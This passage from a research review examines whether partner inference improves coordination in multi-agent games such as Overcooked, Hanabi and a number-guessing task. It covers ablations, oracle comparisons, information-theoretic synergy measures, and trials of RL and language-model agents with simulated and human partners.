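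Language models can also report how well they think they understand their teammates, which is easy to collect but much weaker evidence. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) questioned each agent after every action about the task, its teammates' intentions and its own reasoning. In one game, agents divide money between private investments and a group fund that pays the group more overall. Among agents instructed to keep track of their teammates, the share of investments that went to the fund fell in all four models tested when the group grew from three agents to nine. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet it fell from 83% to 64%, while the agents' average confidence in their shared understanding rose from 0.81 to 0.86. That confidence may have been justified, since in one failed run the agents understood one another and had all concluded that everybody would invest privately. The game sets private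 gain against the common good, so the fall in cooperation isn't purely a coordination failure, but the results show that reported understanding and joint behaviour can move in opposite directions.

Szlatincsán and colleagues also count how often an agent mentions its partner in its written reasoning. This measure has the same weakness, because a prompt that tells the agent to discuss its partner will raise the count whether or not the discussion is useful.

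### Taking inference away, or making it perfect

Researchers can test whether inference causes a gain by removing it and measuring performance again. Goel and colleagues' agent uses its estimate of the partner's skill in the prompt for the language model that plans and in the rule for interrupting the current skill. They tested the agent with the estimate in both places, in either one, and in neither. With partners who preferred plating and washing, in the open kitchen, the full agent averaged 1,533 points and the agent without any estimate averaged 1,080. Using the estimate only to interrupt gave 1,405, and using it only in the prompt gave 1,190. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the estimate to decide when to interrupt. Each average covers 20 runs with a standard deviation above 400, so the 110-point gain from using it only in the prompt could easily be chance, though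 the full difference of 453 probably isn't. In one of the nine settings, the version with no estimate scored highest.

The effect of removing a component is harder to interpret when the agent is a trained network. A network trained without the component has fewer parameters and misses whatever it would have learned from practising predictions, so it may do worse even if the predictions themselves were useless. One alternative is to train the whole agent, then replace the component's output with zeros during the test. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used both methods on an agent that estimates the position and behaviour of a partner it can't see.

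Blanking the signal shows whether the trained agent relies on it, but can exaggerate the signal's value. The rest of the network learned to act with the signal present and may behave strangely when it is removed, whereas an agent trained without it might have found another way to cope. A drop in score also doesn't establish that the signal carried information about the partner. A better test of that would be to feed the agent a signal recorded with a different partner, because the input would look normal but describe the wrong partner.

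The opposite experiment gives the agent oracle partner information, meaning the partner's true intention or next action. The score with this information shows how much the agent could gain if its inference were perfect, and the share of that possible gain which real inference captures is

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{S_{\text{inference}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{baseline}}},$$

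where each $S$ is the team's average score in one condition. A share of 0 means that inference adds nothing, 1 means that it does as well as being told, and a negative share means that it does harm. In Overcooked, for instance, Sivakumaran and colleagues' trained agent captured 52% of the possible gain.

This fraction makes different tasks easier to compare, but it becomes unreliable when the oracle scores only slightly above the baseline. If the baseline scores 80, inference 83 and the oracle 84, the fraction is 75%. If chance had lowered the oracle's score by 2 points, it would have been 150%. When the oracle does no better than the baseline, the fraction is meaningless. If inference doesn't help in such a task, that is no evidence against the inference method, because even perfect knowledge of the partner did not help this agent.

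The oracle score also depends on what the oracle supplies and how well the agent uses it, so it isn't a true ceiling. For a decision about a 20-step task, knowing a partner's next step is less useful than knowing its whole plan. An oracle might have helped ProAgent little, since ProAgent often failed to act on correct estimates, while a better planner could have gained a lot from the same information.

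### What else changed

In a language-model agent, an inference step usually comes as extra instructions, which can help or harm for reasons unrelated to the partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment. Their instruction to predict the partner's next action lengthens the prompt and comes with a description of the actions available to the partner, which is new information. Likewise, when they let an agent see what its partner is doing, the agent also receives the partner's current view of nearby objects, so some of the benefit could come from knowing where objects such as cups are. A control group could receive the same descriptions and views without the instruction to predict.

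Extra computation is another possible cause. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this by having an ordinary agent reason about each decision three times and take the most common answer, with no instruction to think about the partner. This raised the average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 98.7, while telling the agent to reason about its partner's goals and next actions raised it only to 96.4. Additional thinking of any kind therefore seems to explain the second gain as well as theory of mind does.

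Goel and colleagues faced a related problem, because an agent that interrupts itself when its partner does something unexpected also gets more chances to plan. They compared it with an agent that had the same estimate in its prompt but replanned every ten steps. In the open kitchen with the plating and washing partners, the timed agent scored 1,490, nearly matching the original's 1,533, but it replanned 43 times per episode and the original only twice. With another group of partners in the same kitchen, the timed agent scored higher, 515 to 337. Detecting surprises greatly reduced computation but didn't reliably score higher than a timer.

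A subtler difficulty arises when the partner is a copy of the agent, because the agent can predict the copy by working out what it would do in the same place, without learning anything from the copy's behaviour. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that some of their agents did this once both had the same knowledge of where objects were. The method works with a copy but may fail with a partner that has other habits. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained their agent with a copy of itself and then tested it with partners from other model families, which at least shows whether the gain persists with different partners.

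### Information that exists only in the pair

The methods described so far judge a team by its results or by what each agent predicts. Another approach uses information theory to look for signs of coordination in the pattern of the agents' actions. The central quantity is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

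In the salad kitchen, two cooks each choose a vegetable at the same moment and succeed only if they choose differently. This is the logical operation "exclusive or": they succeed when exactly one cook picks the tomato. If each cook decides by tossing a coin, an observer who sees only one choice still gives success a probability of one half, so either choice alone provides 0 bits about the outcome. Both choices together determine the outcome, so they provide 1 bit. Information that several sources provide jointly but not individually is called synergy. If both cooks instead shouted the same order, hearing either one would be enough, and the information would be redundant.

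Partial information decomposition splits the total accordingly. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$,

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are what only one source provides, $R$ is what both provide redundantly, and $S$ is the synergy. In the kitchen this comes to $1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1$. The synergy is as large as it can be, and yet these cooks are tossing coins, know nothing about each other and fail half the time. Synergy is therefore compatible with coordination but isn't proof of it.

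### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) applied these ideas to groups of language-model agents. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size.

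Riedl illustrates the difficulty with ten agents and a target of 55. If all of them guess 5, the total is 50, and if all of them guess 6, it's 60. Agents that react to the feedback in the same way will alternate between the two totals forever. To reach 55, some have to guess consistently higher than others, which is the symmetry problem of the two cooks with ten participants. In preliminary runs, larger groups found the game harder, and groups did better when a higher temperature setting made the model's answers more random. That makes sense if chance differences help the agents to stop making the same guesses.

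The main experiment tested three prompts, each on 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, in which a player repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. The second added a persona, a short description of a character with a job and a personality. The third kept the persona and told the agent to consider what the others might guess.

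Riedl used three measures of how the guesses in one round predict the next. The first estimates how much synergistic information each pair of agents' current guesses contains about the pair's next guesses. The second tests whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does. The third measures how much information three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error. In short games, chance inflates these estimates, so Riedl compared them with estimates from shuffled versions of the same data.

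All three kinds of group showed some synergy, but groups given the third prompt were more stable. Three agents' guesses were of essentially no use in predicting the group's next error under the first two prompts, but were clearly useful under the third ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$). More of the groups given the third prompt also had members with lasting differences in how high they guessed or how they adjusted. Riedl interprets this as agents taking up complementary roles and keeping to them.

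The results for pairwise synergy are less clear, because whether the instruction to consider others raised or lowered it depends on the method of analysis. In the main test, 37% of groups with the plain prompt showed significant synergy, compared with 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to consider others. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that search independently, only the prompt with that instruction passed the test. When he used a simpler correction for trends over time in the same three-level analysis, the other two prompts did better.

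The more stable groups did not win significantly more often. Groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns, so Riedl measured synergy in the first ten rounds only and adjusted for the games that had already ended. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with both did better ($p = 0.014$). The third prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is marginally significant ($p = 0.053$). The estimate also depends on there being no other factor that made groups both more synergistic and more successful, because Riedl could randomize only the prompts.

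The prompt is also a confound, because it tells agents to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group". An agent could follow that advice by deciding to guess high from then on, without inferring anything about the others. It also has little to infer from, since it never sees another agent's guess. A prompt that told agents to pick a role and stick to it, without mentioning what others might think, would help show whether a gain came from inference or from keeping a fixed role.

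Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt. The table gives the share of groups that found the number.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The third prompt also contains a persona, so comparing the last two columns isolates the instruction to consider others. Success rates were lower with the instruction in three of the four models and 2 points higher in the other. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that thinking about the others helped. Personas look more useful, perhaps because they make identical agents slightly different from one another. In the GPT-4.1 groups, the choice of personas made no detectable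 difference.

Qwen3 also often couldn't stop reasoning. An agent that had seen 8 come out too low and 9 too high would conclude that no whole number could be right and reread the instructions, without realising that the others had changed their guesses in the meantime. Other agents went back and forth between the binary-search midpoint and the adjustment that the group seemed to need. Some considered the others' guesses, supposing for instance that everyone else was at 8, but then admitted that they had no way to know. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". The agents often recognised that the group was oscillating, so Riedl attributes the problem to a failure to stop when more thought could not remove the uncertainty. The runs became more reliable with an extra line in the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once, but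 this means that Qwen3 played with slightly different instructions from the other models.

Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking, because it is a property of how the parts of a system relate to one another and also arises among simple reinforcement learners and in the spread of a contagion. Synergy is hard to estimate from short games, and the pairwise measure misses patterns that involve more than two agents. The study also covers only one task and doesn't test whether a group does better than a single agent, which could find the number by ordinary binary search.

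## Do trained agents that model unfamiliar partners coordinate better?

Cooks that use Bayesian Delegation get their list of possible sub-tasks from their designers. Most agents in this field instead learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a game for millions of steps and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. Nobody tells such an agent what a partner might be trying to do, so how it acts with an unfamiliar partner depends largely on the partners it trained with.

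### How self-play produces private conventions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0. He then learns the true number. A pair that trains together settles on a code, such as A for 1 and B for 2, and can score 16. There are 24 such codes, all equally rewarded. If Bob keeps using his own code with an Alice whose code was picked at random from the 24, he will guess right a quarter of the time on average, so he can expect to score −8, compared with 0 for bailing out in every round.

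Bob could also work out the new code. If he bails out whenever he sees an unfamiliar action and remembers what it turned out to mean, he gives up at most three rounds, because he can identify the fourth action by elimination, and he scores at least 13. But self-play never rewards him for learning to do this, since his training partner always uses the same code.

Carroll and colleagues trained agents in self-play on five layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, then paired them with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one, and would stand waiting for a person to collect its soup while the person was filling the other pot. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter, an agent usually expected everyone on a given errand to go in the same direction. It kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the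 person gave way.

To address this, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with an imitation of a person, made by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy people's actions from recorded games. Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher than the self-play agents, and also higher than agents that had trained together in a population. It was ahead in three layouts and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the inflexible agents. Their own agent had learned how people generally play, but it did not explicitly infer anything about the particular person it was playing with.

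Carroll and colleagues also considered that the agent may have benefited from meeting more situations, whether or not they resembled human play, because the imitation behaves more erratically than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also make agents more robust but hadn't solved the problem. Later work has made this explanation look much more likely.

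### Hints in Hanabi

Researchers working on Hanabi had meanwhile built inference into the agents directly. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), all the players maintain the same public belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards that uses only information available to everyone. Before each turn, a shared policy specifies what the acting player will do for every set of cards it might see in its partner's hand. Once the player acts, everyone rules out the hands for which the policy would have chosen something else:

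$$P(\text{hand} \mid \text{action}) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(\text{hand}) = \text{action}]\; P(\text{hand}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the announced rule and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the rule would have produced the action and 0 otherwise. This is the calculation from the corridor with the tomato and the lettuce, except that the partner never slips and the observer knows its policy exactly.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the card game Hanabi, two-player teams averaged 24.17 points out of 25, about 9 more than the best earlier learning agents. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards average about 24.9. The teams' public beliefs about the cards were 40% less uncertain than beliefs based only on the literal content of the hints. So inferring why a teammate gave a hint is very useful in Hanabi, as long as everybody follows the same policy. Foerster and colleagues gave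 all the players the same random seeds so that they would draw the same rule each turn.

The same calculation can produce confident mistakes with a stranger. Carroll and colleagues point out that the trained agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Reasonable inferences can also be wrong, as when a player described by Bard and colleagues assumes that a hint must point to a useful card and mistakes a red 2 for the white 2 that the team needs.

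Self-play agents already score within a point of the maximum in two-player Hanabi, so tests with unfamiliar partners are now more informative. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a standard test, with simulated partners trained by behaviour cloning and by reinforcement learning that keeps their play close to a person's. Earlier researchers had used similar partners but hadn't released them, which made results hard to compare.

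### Training with many kinds of partner

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got better results in Overcooked without using any human recordings in training. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately in self-play and saves three versions of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions, which no longer learn. The partners follow different conventions because they were trained separately, and they vary in skill because some were saved before training finished.

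Agents coordinated much better when their training partners varied in skill. When Strouse and colleagues kept only the fully trained partners, average deliveries per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a partner that imitated a person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding partners with different network designs did not improve results further.

They then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries, and people preferred it to all the alternatives, including an agent trained with an imitation of a person. That imitation was based on fairly little data, half of five recorded games per layout, compared with half of about 16 in Carroll and colleagues' work. The trial shows that an agent can work well with people without human data, but not that such data are useless.

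Most later methods seek a better variety of training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow conventions that clash with one another's. In its Coordination Ring trial, only the CoMeDi agent scored above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, which trains a generator on recorded games to produce new training partners. GAMMA did better with people than Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* instead penalises partners for entering certain states, which pushes them to find other ways of working together.

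The variety of training partners is limited by how they are produced. The helper that spoiled tomato soup for the player who disliked onions had been trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Its training partners all tried to maximise the score, and onion soup scores more, so none of them preferred tomatoes, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* explains. GAMMA had the same problem when its recordings came from partners who never cooked with tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

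Another option is to vary the kitchen during training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers now use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and that almost all of them train and test agents in the same kitchens. Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle arbitrary layouts, and a 2025 study found that it does. Training on varied layouts doesn't remove conventions altogether, though. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal locations coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied locations and varied partners.

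### When memory becomes a partner model

None of these methods requires an explicit partner model, but their agents may still infer things about their partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent has a memory, so it could learn to notice within a game that its partner is slow or prefers one pot. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network learns to do this from reward alone.

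The agent was a standard recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it wasn't explicitly designed or trained to model its partners. It played Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A fast partner might act every other step, and a slow one only after waiting nine steps. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could use an extra action to choose which job its partner did. It had a new partner in every episode, and the speeds used in testing only partly overlapped with those used in training.

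Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with a network that had no memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. The agent made more soup than either and was better at giving partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through an episode, production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

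They also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probes started at chance and improved as the episode went on. They did much worse on an agent that had met the full range of partners but had no control over their jobs. Its memory held even less information about its partners than that of the agent trained with only one. The agent therefore needed both a range of partners and a decision that depended on knowing them. The "only" in the paper's title is a little strong, because the probes also improved over the episode for the agent without control, though by less.

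These networks learned about their partners' ability rather than their intent. The agent itself assigned the partner's job, so it had no unstated sub-task to infer. In another experiment, agents that couldn't see their partner made 9.4 soups per episode after training with varied partners, compared with 5.8 after training with one. They may have inferred the partner's competence from what happened around them, but some of the difference could also come from learning a routine that works with many kinds of partner.

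### Adding an explicit prediction

A network may not learn to model its partner on its own, but designers can train it to. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a second task during training, predicting the next state of the kitchen from its memory and its own action. To do that well, the agent has to anticipate its partner's move. The part of the network that chooses actions never receives the prediction, but it uses the memory that the prediction task shapes. Without this task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

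A probe of the trained agent's memory could classify partners as coming from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. In one situation, the agent added its onion to the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but to the other pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Zhang and colleagues say that the memory captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends. In a trial with 73 people in two Overcooked layouts, their agent scored higher than all five alternatives, even though it had never trained in those layouts and four of the alternatives had. Nobody played with the version that lacked the prediction task, so the trial can't show how much that task contributed.

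Ni and colleagues separated identifying the partner from responding to it. They grouped training partners that work well with one another's teammates, and trained a specialist agent for each group. During a game, networks predict the partner's current intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the system switches to the specialist for the group that the partner most resembles. When agents could see the whole kitchen, this system did at least as well as a single generalist in six of seven layouts. In Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, enlarging the training pool from 5 partners to 75 improved both approaches, but it improved the specialists more. Some of the specialists' advantage may come from having several networks instead of one. However, scores fell when the researchers removed the selection step, so choosing among specialists also helped.

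The system didn't depend much on predicting intentions, since a version that predicted the partner's six basic actions instead scored only a little lower. Another method, which uses Bayesian updating to choose a specialist, was better at picking the action that the partner's own training teammate would have taken, but its average score was lower.

### PIP: estimating a partner out of sight

Yang and colleagues train an agent, PIP (Predicting Intention of Partner), with varied partners and have it explicitly estimate its partner's state. Their main test is Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. When a partner leaves that window, the agent can no longer see where it is or what it is doing.

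PIP produces training partners with a variational autoencoder, the kind of generator that GAMMA uses. An encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers $z$ that describes how a cook plays, and a decoder turns $z$ and the current situation into actions. Choosing new values of $z$ at random gives new partners. When the view is narrow, however, cooks with different habits can leave very similar recordings. If a teammate bringing rice is out of view, a cook who is waiting for the rice looks just like one who is slow, and the generator cannot tell them apart.

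The joint-view encoder addresses this. Yang and colleagues first train a "teacher" encoder that sees everything visible to either cook. They then train a "student" that sees only one cook's window and has to match the teacher's description:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{teacher}}(z) \,\|\, q_{\text{student}}(z)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's usual training loss, the KL term measures how far the student's estimate of $z$ is from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ is 10. Afterwards they use only the student's decoder, to supply partners for training. The encoder therefore never infers anything about a partner during a game. Its contribution is to the variety of the training partners.

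A separate recurrent network does the inference and maintains two beliefs. The behavioural belief predicts the mix of actions the partner will take over the next nine steps, and the mix after that. The location belief predicts which 2-by-2 block of the kitchen the partner is in now, and where it will be up to 20 steps later. The simulator supplies the true answers during training but not during play. To discourage overconfidence about the partner's location, Yang and colleagues blur the correct answer, giving some weight to every block the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it.

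The beliefs reach the policy through a single addition,

$$\bar{h}_t = h_t + W m_t + c,$$

where $h_t$ is the memory of the network that chooses actions and $m_t$ is the belief message. The message contains a transformed copy of the belief network's internal state and a number for how uncertain the current location is. $W$ and $c$ start at zero, so the agent begins as an ordinary one and learns from reward how to use the message. Reward can't change the belief network itself, which keeps it focused on describing the partner. Despite the agent's name, these beliefs concern the partner's actions and positions, and no part of PIP names a goal such as "make a mushroom burrito".

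### What each part of PIP contributes

Yang and colleagues tested combinations of these parts in an open kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners who had different preferences, such as liking to chop or avoiding washing up. They used GAMMA as the baseline.

| Version | Reward (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 163.3 ± 10.6 |
| Joint-view encoder only | 181.6 ± 9.1 |
| Both beliefs only | 183.1 ± 12.3 |
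| Encoder and behavioural belief | 211.0 ± 8.5 |
| Encoder and location belief | 213.2 ± 5.2 |
| Encoder and both beliefs | 249.0 ± 12.2 |

The encoder alone adds 18 points and the beliefs alone add 20, and neither gain is much larger than its uncertainty, but together they add 86. With the better training partners, the beliefs add 67 points, or 37%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that an agent can't learn to distinguish partners, or to respond to their differences, if its training partners are all fairly similar.

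Network size alone doesn't explain the added gain. Enlarging GAMMA's network to about PIP's size lowered its score to 145.8. Training GAMMA's existing network to also predict the partner's action and future location lowered it to 88.7, and doing both gave 96.0. These versions lacked the joint-view encoder, so the fair comparison is with the beliefs-only version, which still scored much higher at 183.1, rather than with PIP's 249.0. Zhang and colleagues' agent benefited from a prediction task that shared its memory, so prediction doesn't always interfere with acting. The two studies used prediction targets and networks that were too different to tell why their results differed.

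Results also varied by layout:

| Layout | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 |
| Forced-Coord | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 |

The largest relative gain, 63%, was in Ring, a narrow loop around a central obstacle. Yang and colleagues suggest that a partner's hidden position is easier to predict in a loop because the partner can move in so few ways. They tested the parts separately only in the open kitchen, so some of the gain in Ring could come from the better training partners.

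In Forced-Coord, where counters keep the cooks apart and they have to hand items over, PIP's lead of 1.4 points is far smaller than the errors. This result is probably weak evidence about inference, because an agent can hardly benefit from knowing where its partner is if the pair can't complete the basic task. Delivering a correct three-ingredient burrito earns each cook at least 40 points under the game's reward formula, so a score of 25 means teams delivered fewer than one per episode on average.

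### Blanking the belief message

To see whether the trained agent relies on its beliefs, Yang and colleagues set the message to zero during play and changed nothing else. This hardly affected the agent's choice of actions while the partner was in view. The effect grew once the partner had left, then shrank again after a long absence. This is expected, because the agent doesn't need to estimate what it can see, and an estimate based on a very old sighting is little better than a guess.

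They also divided the 12 partners into four groups by the share of time they were out of view. The intact agent scored higher with every group, and its lead was largest with the partners it saw least. However, each group has only three partners, who may also differ in other ways. Blanking can exaggerate a signal's value, but the version trained with the encoder and no beliefs also scored well below the full agent.

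Some of PIP's lead may come from predicting what a visible partner will do next, not just from making up for missing sight. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the agents with a full view of the open kitchen, PIP scored 256.2, barely more than with the narrow window, while GAMMA scored only 143.3. If PIP's beliefs merely replaced missing sight, giving GAMMA a full view should have closed most of the gap. The comparison isn't clean, though, because these agents trained with partners who could see everything and were then tested with partners who couldn't.

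### The trial with 66 people

Sixty-six people each played three two-minute games of Burrito-PO in random order, one with PIP, one with GAMMA and one with GOAT, a successor to GAMMA that searches for training partners the agent handles badly. They didn't know which agent was which. Teams with PIP averaged 476 points, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT, and 48 of the 66 people ranked PIP first. Participants also rated PIP more predictable, giving it 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for GAMMA and 3.1 for GOAT.

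The trial is good evidence that PIP is a better partner than the other two agents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inference because it compared whole agents. PIP also trained with more varied partners than GAMMA did, and people never played with the version that had the encoder but no beliefs. In simulation, that version improved on GAMMA by about 11% and the full agent improved on it by about 52%, but each component's share of the improvement may differ with people, who can adapt to their partner during a game.

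### Is variety enough?

Varied training partners are arguably most of what an agent needs. Fictitious Co-Play, which has no explicit partner model, outperformed agents trained on human data. PIP's beliefs brought only a small and uncertain gain until its training partners improved. A recurrent agent trained with varied partners can also learn its own partner model when one is useful, so a separate component may be redundant.

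The weakness in this argument is that scores also rose in each comparison where researchers added inference but kept the training partners the same. Specialists did better when Ni and colleagues chose between them by watching the partner, Zhang and colleagues' agent did better with its prediction task than without it, and PIP did better with its beliefs than without them. More variety among training partners isn't always better, either. Zhang and colleagues' training partners behaved less differently from one another than CoMeDi's did (0.30 against 0.43 by Zhang and colleagues' own measure), yet their agent did better with people. Explicit inference seems to be worth adding when the partner is often out of sight or when different partners call for incompatible responses, as long as the agent has trained with enough kinds of partner to learn from.

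A separate partner model could also have uses that a robust policy doesn't. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that training with diverse partners improves the agent's own policy but doesn't give it an explicit, reusable model of its current partner.

The evidence that inference improves coordination comes almost entirely from small games with simulated partners, and most of it concerns predicting actions, positions or skill rather than goals. Trials with people show that the complete agents work, but none changed only the inference while keeping the training partners fixed. Yang and colleagues could run such a trial with two agents they already have, PIP and a version with its encoder but without its beliefs.

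## Do language-model agents coordinate better when they predict their partners?

PIP needed a separate network and many simulated partners to estimate what a partner was doing. A language model can attempt the same thing without training in the game, given only an extra instruction in the prompt. It reads a description of the kitchen, writes a sentence about what its partner is probably doing, and uses that sentence to choose its own action. Most of the evidence so far suggests that the instruction alone improves coordination little and can make it worse, although training a model to predict its partner looks more promising.

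### What an early success measured

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had three language-model agents play a text-based bomb-defusing game. The agents search five connected rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb takes up to three coloured wire cutters, used in the right order. Each agent carries two of the three colours, so some bombs can need more than one agent. An agent sees the contents of its own room and its teammates' locations, and can send a message every round. A team has 30 rounds and can earn at most 90 points.

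The agents remembered only the last two rounds. In one version of the experiment, Li and colleagues told each agent to keep a written record of what it believed about the task, such as the colour sequence of a bomb it had inspected. Teams of GPT-4 agents earned all 90 points with or without the record, but the record cut their average time from 28.3 rounds to 12.3. Agents trained by reinforcement learning for 45 million steps took 11.0 rounds, and a central planner with perfect information took 6.0.

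The agents also answered questions about one another, such as whether Charlie knew what was in the room Alpha had just entered, and human judges marked the answers. With the record, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on questions about what a teammate knew, and from 64% to 69% on questions about what a teammate thought the agent itself knew.

This experiment is better evidence for the value of memory than of intent inference, though later papers cite it as evidence that theory of mind improves teamwork. The record described rooms, bombs and tools, not what the teammates had in mind. Its most direct effect was to stop agents from attempting impossible actions, like walking into a room that doesn't adjoin theirs. The share of outputs that were valid actions rose from 72% to 86%. An agent with better notes would finish sooner even if it ignored its teammates. It would also answer questions about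 them better, because working out what Charlie knows about Room 5 requires remembering who has been there. Li and colleagues suggest recording teammates' knowledge as a next step. The experiment also had only three trials per condition, and the agents could simply tell each other their plans.

### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran a much larger test that separates these ingredients. A simulated human and a robot, both controlled by the same language model, do household tasks from PARTNR, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages. As usual in PARTNR, only the human can do some jobs, such as switching on a lamp.

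The researchers turned three features on and off independently:

- **Seeing the partner.** While the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple. Otherwise it learns only that the partner is in another room.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** When the agents meet, each learns the location and condition of every object the other knows about, but not who found or moved it.
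- **Predicting the partner.** Each time an agent plans, it has to reason about both agents' next actions and name the partner's before choosing its own.

That makes eight combinations, which they tested with four models on 1,000 tasks each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2.

Every model wasted less effort on unnecessary rearrangements when it could see its partner. The rate fell from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini, from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek, and by 3 to 4 points for the two Llamas. Success rates changed much less, rising by at most 1.3 points and falling by 2.1 for the smaller Llama, with a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points on each rate. Sharing object knowledge made Gemini and DeepSeek about a quarter faster, again with almost no change in success.

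When the smaller Llama had shared object knowledge but couldn't see its partner, its success rate dropped from 60.9% to 54.3% and its wasted effort rose. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it kept learning about new objects with no sign that its partner was already dealing with them, so both agents went after the same things. Its success rate was highest, at 62.3%, when it had shared object knowledge and could also see its partner.

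Requiring a prediction had a more consistent effect. Each cell gives the success rate without prediction, then with it:

| What the agents could see or share | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9% → 55.0% | 76.0% → 72.9% | 80.4% → 76.0% | 82.3% → 75.2% |
| Object knowledge | 54.3% → 56.2% | 76.9% → 72.1% | 79.9% → 75.8% | 82.2% → 75.6% |
| Partner's state | 58.8% → 56.6% | 76.2% → 72.5% | 81.2% → 79.1% | 83.6% → 78.4% |
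| Both | 62.3% → 57.2% | 77.5% → 72.8% | 81.1% → 78.6% | 82.4% → 80.0% |

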